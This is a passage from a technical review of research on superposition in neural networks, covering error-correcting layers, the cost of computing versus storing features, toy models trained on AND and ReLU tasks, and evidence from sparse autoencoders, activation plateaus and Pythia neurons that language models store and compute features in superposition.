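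### Correcting errors between layers

An approximate AND may be accurate enough to read once, but in a deep network each layer's errors carry into the next layer's inputs and can grow exponentially with depth.

Further computation requires a gap between the readings for a feature being present and absent, and linear separability doesn't guarantee one. Hänni and colleagues give the example of two features defined on a square, one present when the horizontal coordinate is positive and the other when the vertical coordinate is. A straight line perfectly separates present from absent for each feature, but points just either side of the line are almost identical, and no MLP layer, however wide, makes the AND of the two features linearly separable. Their constructions therefore require every reading to be within a fixed distance of 0 or 1.

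Their remedy is to follow each layer that computes with another that restores the gap. The correction layer computes no new features. It works in three steps:

1. It reads every feature from the noisy vector.
2. It writes each feature to a small random set of coordinates, as +1 or −1 at random. In a layer of width 10,000 with four active features, each set has about 50 coordinates.
3. It rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

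The rounding function is a staircase made of ReLUs. One step is 3 · ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3 · ReLU(x − ⅔), which turns 0.2 into exactly 0 and 0.8 into exactly 1. This removes any error below a third. Larger errors are not fully removed. For example, an input of 0.4 becomes 0.2. The result is a new code for the same features, and the only remaining interference comes from features that share coordinates.

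The layer can fail in two ways. In a collision, three or more active features write to the same coordinate and their sum falls outside the range from −2 to 2. In an interference failure, the reading errors at a coordinate add up to more than 1/3. Interference limits how many features a layer can handle. With m features and width d, each coordinate receives about m/√(dk) features. If each reading has an error of about 1/√d and the signs are random, the total error at a coordinate is about √(m/√(dk))/√d. For a fixed k, this error stays small only while m is below roughly d^1.5.

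Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to construct a network that simulates a logical circuit with m gates per level. The network has a width of about m^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithms, and twice the circuit's depth. It works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit stays sparse. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument is a proof sketch whose supporting material is still a draft, so this result is less secure than the single-layer one.

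Rounding also requires each feature to be either on or off. A graded feature with a strength of 0.6 would come out as 0.8, losing information that a later layer might need. Hänni and colleagues list this restriction among the limitations of their work. As weak evidence that real models correct errors, they cite experiments on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in which small changes to an activation vector hardly changed the output. A rounding step would have this effect, but other mechanisms could too.

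### Storing features is much cheaper than computing them

The width needed to store features grows with the logarithm of their number, provided only a few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features requires much more width than storing them.

The lower bound comes from counting functions. A network can output the ANDs of m′ different pairs of inputs in m′! possible orders, and each order is a different function. If one architecture must be able to compute all of these functions by changing only its parameters, each function needs its own parameter setting. Nearly all of these settings take at least log₂(m′!) bits to write down, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. A network with a fixed number of layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights, so if each weight has a fixed number of bits, n must be at least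 of order √(m′ log m′).

The gap widens quickly. The middle column of the table uses Vompa's formula from the previous section, with two active features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 99% chance of success. The last column assumes two square weight matrices with eight bits per weight.

| Features | Width sufficient to store them | Neurons needed to compute them in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 | 1,100 |
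| 1 billion | 420 | 42,000 |
| 1 trillion | 530 | 1.5 million |

The bound keeps the same form even if the network is wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the inputs that activate exactly one of the listed pairs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker, but a network that may make mistakes still needs on the order of m′ bits as long as the list contains at most half of all pairs. With the same assumptions about layers and weights, that means about √m′ neurons.

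Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. Their main idea is to give each output its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Both inputs of an AND write to every neuron in its set, and an added constant of −1 keeps each neuron inactive unless it receives both. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each input has one set of neurons for all its pairs, and the neurons shared by two inputs' sets compute their AND.

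Output channels work well for inputs that appear in few ANDs. An input that appeared in thousands would write to a large share of the layer and interfere with the other computations, so Adler and Shavit switch to shared input codes once an input affects more than m′^(1/4) outputs. Their network then averages over each channel, compresses the results into a new code and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. The outputs are exact, so these blocks can be chained to any depth without errors building up. The basic version allows only two active inputs, and allowing k active inputs multiplies the required network size by about k · 2^k · log m.

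The lower bound is consistent with the all-pairs layer, which computes about m²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to realise every member of a large family of functions, and that a single specialised function can need far fewer neurons. The all-pairs layer computes one fixed collection of outputs, so it needs no parameters to specify which collection. Reordering the outputs would change only the readout, whose weights are not included in the number of neurons.

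A trained language model is a single function, so we can't use the bound to work out how many features its MLP layers compute. The bound becomes relevant if the list of features is close to arbitrary. For example, the pairing of first names and surnames of known people has little pattern that a model could use to store the list more compactly, whereas many grammar rules have a lot. For facts like these name pairings, the number of parameters is probably a better guide to how much a model can compute than the number of neurons.

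### What training finds on the AND task

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained on lists of ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer on the all-pairs task and got a different solution.

The standard network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. A trained linear readout produced the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs. Each neuron had only two distinct input weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which weight. Unlike in the designed layer, no input weight was near zero, and every neuron contributed to every output.

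To see how such a layer computes the AND of inputs a and b, sort the neurons by the signs of their weights for these two inputs. Ignoring all other inputs and setting the neuron's constant to 0.05, Newgas gets the following outputs:

| Weights for a and b | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
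| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The other 98 inputs add noise, and the readout reduces it by averaging over the many neurons of each type. Hänni and colleagues use the same combination of signs to read ANDs from layers with random weights, so training may have had to change the initial layer less than one would expect.

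Newgas estimates that the variance of the error in this dense solution is proportional to k²/n for k active inputs and n neurons. In the sparse design, with the subset size from the proof, the variance is proportional to k/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dense solution is therefore better when few inputs are active and the layer is wide. The estimate is approximate but agrees with the training runs, in which the dense solution disappeared once about ten of the 100 inputs were active. Some networks then added the two inputs, giving an output of about 0.4(a + b).

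This is good evidence that training can make neurons share a real computation. But Newgas helped the network by giving it inputs that were not in superposition, and by weighting the loss so that the rare cases with one or both inputs active counted as much in total as the very common cases with neither.

### One hundred ReLUs and fifty neurons

A series of three papers tested a simpler task and reached different conclusions. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, and the later two partly correct and extend his earlier work.

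In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. A fixed random matrix embeds the features in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, an MLP layer with 50 neurons adds its output to the stream, and the transpose of the embedding matrix maps the result to the outputs. The stream carries x past the MLP, so the neurons should only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

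Braun and colleagues compared their trained network with a baseline that gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss, and several neurons contributed to each feature. It seemed to compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons. The researchers suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

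Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The 100 random directions in the stream are not exactly perpendicular, so reading x back from it gives x − Mx instead of x. The matrix M contains the overlaps between directions with their signs reversed, each typically about 0.03 in size. To reach the target, the MLP must supply ReLU(x) + Mx. The Mx term, which cancels the linear interference in the stream, is a second task that the researchers had not intended.

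To find out which task produced the advantage, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain MLP directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and varied M:

- With M set to zero, the network did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs. The baseline's loss is easy to calculate. Always answering zero for a feature costs (1/2)(1/3) = 0.167 on inputs where it is active, and half the features are ignored, so the average is 0.083.
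- With random matrices in place of the original M, the advantage returned. It grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank.
- A network trained with M and then fine-tuned without it went straight back to the baseline loss. The mixing term had therefore not just helped training to find a good solution for the ReLUs.

The weights fit this account, since the neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace given by the largest components of M. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by factoring M alone into two matrices also beat the baseline, but did not match the trained network. The full mechanism remains unknown, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. Even so, the results with M set to zero are hard to explain if the network was computing all 100 ReLUs in superposition.

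### Changing the loss

The negative result did not settle whether 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLUs well, because training may just have led to another solution. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and changed the loss from mean squared error to the mean fourth power of the errors. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs.

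The fourth power makes large errors count more relative to small ones. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½ under squared error, and as much as sixteen under the fourth power. Ignoring half the features produces large errors on those features, while sharing neurons spreads smaller errors over all the features.

With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power of the error it handled all 100 about equally well. To measure this, the researchers divided the spread of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, and squared error gave 0.999. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a ratio between 0.028 and 0.046, with little variation over ten runs.

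The trained network connects each feature to between 5 and 7 neurons with a large positive weight, about 0.34, and to the rest with a small negative weight, about −0.02. Each neuron has large weights from between 10 and 12 features. When a feature's value is 1, its strongly connected neurons each receive about 0.34, and the others receive about −0.02, which the ReLU sets to zero. When its value is −1, the strongly connected neurons receive about −0.34 and output zero, and the others receive only about 0.02. The neurons' outputs therefore distinguish positive values from negative ones, which is necessary for computing a ReLU.

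Two features chosen at random would share about 0.6 neurons on average. Suppose they share one neuron, and their values are 1 and −1. The shared neuron receives 0.34 − 0.34 = 0 and outputs 0, so the first feature loses part of its signal. This is the nonlinear interference described at the start of the section, but it affects only one of the five or more neurons that carry the feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by changing the network. They took the neuron values that one feature produces and moved them to the neurons of another feature with an equally long code. The largest output was then the second feature in every such pair, so the choice of neurons identifies the feature and the exact values do not. They also rebuilt the network from simpler descriptions and compared the losses:

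| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained code, with all weights set by three numbers | 1.13 |
| Hand-designed code, five neurons per feature, overlaps minimised | 1.12 |
| Random code, five neurons per feature, overlaps not minimised | 1.90 |
| Half the features computed, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |
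| Random network | about 56 |

In the first three networks, the readout is a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the standard best linear approximation to their inverse. The three numbers are the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the readout. This short description comes within 13% of the trained loss, which is strong evidence that it captures the main mechanism. The remaining gap comes from differences among the large weights and small adjustments to the readout. For example, neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, but this explains only about two thirds of the variation.

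The computation is approximate. When only one feature is active, its output is about 0.81 times the correct value. Scaling down every output reduces the false readings for the many absent features but adds a predictable error to the present one. Adding the random 1,000-dimensional embedding back, without the residual connection, made almost no difference to the solution. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, also spread its error fairly evenly, though the researchers did not check whether it used the same code.

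Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks they trained. They measured how much interference the best linear readout of each learned code leaves, compared with the theoretical minimum from the previous section. Networks trained with squared error left 19 to 32 times the minimum, while those trained with the fourth power of the error left only 1.0002 times the minimum, about as little as a random code. Only the fourth power therefore kept all the features readable.

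Networks trained with squared error can still share neurons among features. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues and the AND network of Newgas both did so, with the error weighted differently across features or cases. They probably differ from the ReLU network because the remaining interference adds less to their loss. The absolute-value network has a final ReLU that removes negative errors, and Newgas reduced the weight of the common cases in which both inputs are absent. The ReLU network has neither adjustment, and with its plain linear readout, small errors on the 98 or so absent features can outweigh the benefit of representing the active ones.

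None of these networks was trained on the loss used to pretrain language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it also penalises large mistakes heavily. That might favour sharing neurons between features, but the toy models don't show whether it does.

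## Evidence that language models store features in superposition

Researchers chose the features in the toy models of the previous two sections, so they knew how many there were. Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained language model. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, showing superposition in the residual stream requires finding more features than the stream has dimensions, and a decoder that recovers each of them. The existing evidence meets only parts of this standard. It ranges from a simple count to experiments that change the stream and measure the effect on the model.

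### Counting tokens and names

The simplest argument is Nanda's comparison of 50,000 tokens with 768 residual stream dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. Names, places and facts increase the imbalance because there are far more of them than tokens. Nanda adds that useful features have a long tail. Once a model has features for common properties, such as "this is Python code", rarer features, such as "this is a glossary of interpretability terms", would still improve its predictions slightly. Rare features cause little interference, so the model benefits from adding more of them.

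The argument assumes that every token or name needs its own feature. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains why this need not be so, using the example of on/off neurons that represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A network could represent them with 16 neurons, one per object. It could also use eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, and identify each object by a combination of two features. Or it could number the objects in binary and use only four neurons. Olah calls the eight-neuron code composition and the four-neuron code superposition.

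A model can represent a large vocabulary by combining a small number of features. Sixteen on/off features have 65,536 combinations, enough to give each of 50,000 tokens its own, and a 768-dimensional stream has room for 16 features without any overlap. Tokens are also an unusually easy case because there is always exactly one current token. Olah points out that m bits can distinguish exponentially many mutually exclusive items, but can hold only m features that combine freely.

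However, composition limits what a later layer can read. Suppose a neuron must respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. In the eight-neuron code, a linear readout gives each object a colour score plus a shape score. The scores of the two wanted objects add up to the same total as those of the two unwanted ones, so no threshold can have both wanted objects above it and both unwanted ones below it.

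Names pose the same problem. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan were basketball stars, but a typical Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan was not, so the model has to recognise the particular pair of first name and surname. This makes names a better argument for superposition than tokens. The number of names makes superposition plausible but doesn't establish that models use it, because after recognising a name, an MLP layer could write a combination of shared attributes to the stream, such as sport, country and period, instead of a separate feature for each person.

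### Overlaps in the output layer

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the directions that models assign to tokens, using the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for every token. Each row of the matrix is a direction in the residual stream, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final residual vector.

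Liu and colleagues measured four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). For each model, they scaled the rows to unit length and calculated the overlap of every pair. No row had zero length, so every token has a direction. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. They describe these data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

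Borobia and colleagues showed that random directions have overlaps of this size too, so the result is little evidence about whether training arranged the rows in a special way. It does show that the rows spread over most of the available dimensions. If they lay in only 16 dimensions, their mean squared overlap would be at least about 1/16, or 0.06, which is much larger than 1/768, or 0.0013. This rules out the extreme version of composition, in which a handful of features encodes the whole vocabulary.

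Token rows composed of many shared features can overlap as much as random directions do, even when the model has no more features than dimensions. Suppose a model has 768 perpendicular features, and each token's row is the sum of all of them with random signs. The mean squared overlap between rows is then 1/768, exactly as if each token had its own random direction. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that tokens are the features. Under that assumption the output heads are clearly in superposition, but the overlaps cannot be used to test the assumption.

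Liu and colleagues also argue from the way prediction error shrinks as models grow. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by pulling the lengths of feature directions either towards zero or towards one. The two settings gave different patterns:

- With little superposition, the loss came from features that the network had dropped. If the frequency of a feature is proportional to 1/rank^α, with α above 1, theory predicts that the loss falls as 1/d^(α − 1).
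- With strong superposition, the loss came from squared overlaps and fell roughly as 1/d for three very different frequency patterns. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

Token frequencies in real text have an α close to 1, so without superposition the loss should barely fall as the residual stream gets wider. In the four model families, the part of the loss that depends on width fell in proportion to width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04.

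This agreement is suggestive, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should account for some of the improvement. They also fit a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. Other theories of why larger models predict better don't involve superposition.

The measurements also don't cover the layers in between. The output head shows how the model reads off the next token at the end of the network, but most of the features that interest researchers, such as a topic or an error in code, would be in the middle.

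### Dictionaries with millions of latents

Sparse autoencoders can search the middle layers without assuming that tokens are features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Many of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens:

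| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. About 65% of the latents were dead, which leaves about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, but even if its residual stream had 20,000 dimensions, there would be almost 600 live latents per dimension. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. Only 7% were dead, which leaves about 15 million.

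These counts of live latents don't prove superposition, because a live latent may not be a feature. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and in the table the number of live ones keeps rising with that choice. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time could reconstruct every vector perfectly by filling the whole space with latents, but it would reveal no structure.

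The reconstructions are also incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual vectors with their SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The evidence for some latents is much stronger. Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in images, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. They also changed the values of latents and got corresponding changes in the model's output. These checks are evidence for the latents tested, but not for the millions of others.

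In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and generated vectors with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, which matched the data.

Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. The designs limit the number of active latents differently. TopK allows a fixed number for every vector, and Korznikov and colleagues think this stricter rule leaves less room for wrong solutions.

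A dictionary can explain so much variance with the wrong directions because it contains so many of them. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any particular vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Each further direction can account for a similar share of what is left. Twenty well-chosen directions can therefore account for most of the vector's squared length even if none of them corresponds to a true feature.

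A second data set was more like language, with some features thousands of times more frequent than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The recovery measure is also lenient, because it matches each feature to its nearest latent and several features can share the same one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger set of artificial tests, matches each latent to at most one feature.

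The artificial data contained 32 features per dimension and most of the SAEs missed them, so a poor dictionary is not evidence against superposition. These failures also mean that a large dictionary with a good reconstruction is only weak evidence for superposition.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real activations with versions whose latent directions could barely change during training. They mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the "soft-frozen" version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With an average of 160 active latents, this version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the matching ordinary SAE. In another SAE design, a language model's descriptions of the soft-frozen latents predicted their activation with 88% accuracy, compared with 90%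 for the ordinary SAE.

The soft constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in this space have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The version with completely fixed random directions is a stricter control, and it did noticeably worse on some measures. It explained only 58% of the variance. On a test that edits one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, it scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while the ordinary SAE scored between 0.72 and 0.74. But when a classifier had to recognise a concept such as sentiment or programming language from a single latent, both scored 0.70 in one comparison. Trained dictionaries contain something that random ones lack, but several standard scores barely differ between the two.

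Borobia and colleagues found further evidence of learned structure in the geometry of dictionaries. They calculated the interference that remains under the best linear readout for 40 released matrices, most of them from SAEs. All 40 had more mean-square interference than random directions of the same shape, by up to 20%. SAEs trained in the same way on a model with random weights had at most 0.65% more than the theoretical minimum in all ten layers they compared. The excess therefore comes from what the language model learned and not from training the SAE. This is evidence that the directions have structure, but not that each one is a feature.

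A latent that matches a real direction may still represent a short-lived feature. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that neighbouring layers systematically cancel parts of each other's output. They suggest that a layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones. If so, a dictionary for a single layer mixes features that later layers use with features that the next layer removes. Both kinds take up space in the stream at that point, but only the first kind is stored for later computation.

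### Pushing activations off a plateau

The most informative evidence so far comes from changing the residual stream and observing how the model responds. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from a prediction of the theory of computation in superposition. A network that computes in superposition has to remove interference while preserving features, as the rounding layers in the previous section do. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of several features' directions.

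Small changes to a language model's activations have almost no effect further on, which researchers call an activation plateau. The experiment measured how far the stream has to move before it leaves the plateau. In the main version, on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, it had four steps:

1. Take the residual vector at the last token of a five-token text, at layer 2.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction by some angle, keeping its length the same.
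3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the vector at the second-to-last layer has moved. Take the median over 30 texts.
4. Find the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair. They set the threshold for each pair at half the largest response of the less responsive direction.

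The results for each pair give an exponent p. Suppose we scale the two directions so that each one leaves the plateau at a push of size 1. An even mixture of size r has a component of r/√2 along each direction. In the researchers' model, the mixture leaves the plateau when the p-th powers of these components add up to 1:

2(r/√2)^p = 1, so r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

If p is 2, r is 1 and the mixture is as effective as either pure direction. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push. In the limit of large p, each direction has an independent threshold and the mixture needs a 41% larger push.

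The value 2 is the natural dividing line because it corresponds to a quadratic response. For any quadratic function Q and any two perpendicular unit directions u and v,

Q((u + v)/√2) + Q((u − v)/√2) = Q(u) + Q(v).

The two mixtures are therefore exactly as sensitive, on average, as the two pure directions. A quadratic response can't make every feature direction more sensitive than the mixtures between them, whether or not the features are in superposition.

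The researchers compared three kinds of candidate features with three controls. The first kind consisted of 33 contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations on matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Fourteen were for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. The second kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, and the third from the 33 most active latents of an SAE. The last column of the table gives the extra push required for an even mixture, calculated from the mean exponent.

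| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Differences of random texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | under 1% |

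The effect is small, but the controls make it hard to dismiss. The strictest control uses differences between random texts, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed in the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. Contrastive directions also gave mean exponents above 2 in five other models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Yi-1.5-9B, and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the response. The MELBO result is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2. SAE latents were tested only on Gemma-2-9B.

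The true exponent may be higher than these estimates. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a small network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from up to 16,384 known features. Exact feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents between 2.3 and 2.6, close to those from the contrastive directions in the language models. The small network has random weights and an unusual nonlinear function, so this result is better evidence for the method than for any particular exponent.

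Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may reflect a general robustness that models learn for other reasons. The cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues report might also contribute to the plateaus. In preliminary work, a search for directions with the highest exponent found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

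This result also does not establish superposition on its own, because the test used 33 contrastive directions in a stream of 3,584 dimensions and so did not identify more features than dimensions. A model with 3,584 perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each would also have an exponent above 2. The experiment shows that later layers treat some meaningful directions differently from mixtures of them, which superposition with error correction predicts and a purely quadratic response cannot produce. To infer superposition, we still need a reason to think that the model has many more such directions than the 33 tested, and at present that reason comes mostly from the counting argument and the dictionaries.

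### Features that are not single directions

In all of this evidence, a feature is treated as one direction with one strength, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) argues this using circular features. It builds on earlier studies of small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Those networks place the numbers on a circle and add them by a method called the "clock" algorithm.

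A circular feature can inflate a count of features, as the map of cities did earlier. The months of the year may be 12 positions on a single two-dimensional feature rather than 12 separate features. A single SAE latent can't represent a whole circle, so the SAE covers it with several latents, each active on a different part. A larger dictionary can divide the same circle more finely. Some of the millions of latents in the largest dictionaries may therefore represent pieces of curves or surfaces, though nobody knows how many.

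Curved structure could also explain the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a model's normal activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Later layers might then pull small deviations back towards that surface, without the model having a fixed direction for each feature. This would be broadly consistent with their measurements.

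Multidimensional features can still be in superposition. A stream of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 1,024 perpendicular planes. If a model has more circular features than that, some of their planes must overlap, and reading one circle picks up interference from others, as it does with single directions. The objection does change the unit that researchers should count, and it weakens any estimate based on the number of tokens or latents.

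## Evidence that language models share neurons among features

Superposition is harder to demonstrate among neurons than in the residual stream. To demonstrate it in one layer of Pythia 1B, researchers would have to identify more than 8,192 features that the layer computes and recover each one from the layer's 8,192 neurons. They would also need to rule out a rotated code by showing that the neuron axes matter. If the layer works like the trained toy networks, each feature should also depend on a few neurons that it shares with other features. Several studies in this section meet some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

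### Three neurons for "social security"

The first claimed case comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who trained sparse probes for more than 100 features on seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons to predict whether a feature is present. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have its own neuron. If the probe needs several, the layer may spread the feature over them.

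The features included 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. For each compound, the researchers collected 2,000 short passages ending in it. They added 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different word, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising only one of the words. They left out Pythia's first layer because its MLP runs in parallel with attention and receives only the current token.

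Many single neurons separated a compound from these alternatives almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia 70M fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Looking only at those top examples would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

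For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fired on the phrase and mostly did not fire when only one of its words was present. Each neuron also fired on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed. They give similar examples from Pythia 1B for all 21 compounds, and believe this is the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model.

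A layer can detect a word pair well by adding the responses of a few unreliable neurons. Suppose a text contains a million different word pairs, and each neuron responds to a random 1% of them. One neuron then responds to 10,000 pairs, two given neurons have about 100 pairs in common, and three have about one. If every response has strength 1, the layer can detect a pair by checking whether the three neurons that respond to it total more than 2.5. In a real layer the strengths vary, and an unrelated pair that activates one neuron very strongly could pass this threshold. Using more neurons per pair reduces the risk.

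This works because only one word pair can end at any given token. If two pairs could be present together, one might activate two of the neurons and the other might activate the third, and the total would look the same as for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues add that word pairs are clearly present or absent, since a neuron needs only the current word and the previous one, which an attention head can supply. Compound words are close to a best case for sharing neurons, so they provide little evidence about how layers compute features that are graded or often overlap. Even compound words can overlap with other features, since a neuron may also respond to the language or topic of the text at the same token.

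### Random bases and negative biases

A rotated code could also produce neurons that respond to many phrases. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the neuron activations by a random matrix, making each new coordinate a random mixture of all the neurons. They selected the 100 most promising coordinates for each compound word, trained a one-coordinate probe on each, and compared the best 50 with the best 50 original neurons. They repeated this with five random matrices. Individual neurons predicted the compounds better than random mixtures did, which is good evidence that the neuron axes matter.

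One to five neurons usually stood out for a compound, but the rest of the best 50 also did well. As the probes used more neurons, their error fell steadily up to a certain number, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that this number might indicate how many neurons the layer uses for a compound. But the probes only had to distinguish a compound from phrases sharing one of its words, so the number could be too low for a layer that must also reject every other phrase. Differences in the surrounding text may also have helped the random mixtures, in which case the comparison understates how much the neuron axes matter.

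The model's weights provide a second line of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, many neurons combined large input weights with large negative biases. The researchers expected this pattern from a simple construction that stores n mutually exclusive features in two dimensions.

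The construction places the features evenly around a circle of radius α. Reading out one feature gives α² when that feature is present and α² cos(2π/n) when its neighbour is. For a ReLU to return exactly 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the bias b and radius must satisfy

b = −α² cos(2π/n) and α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1.

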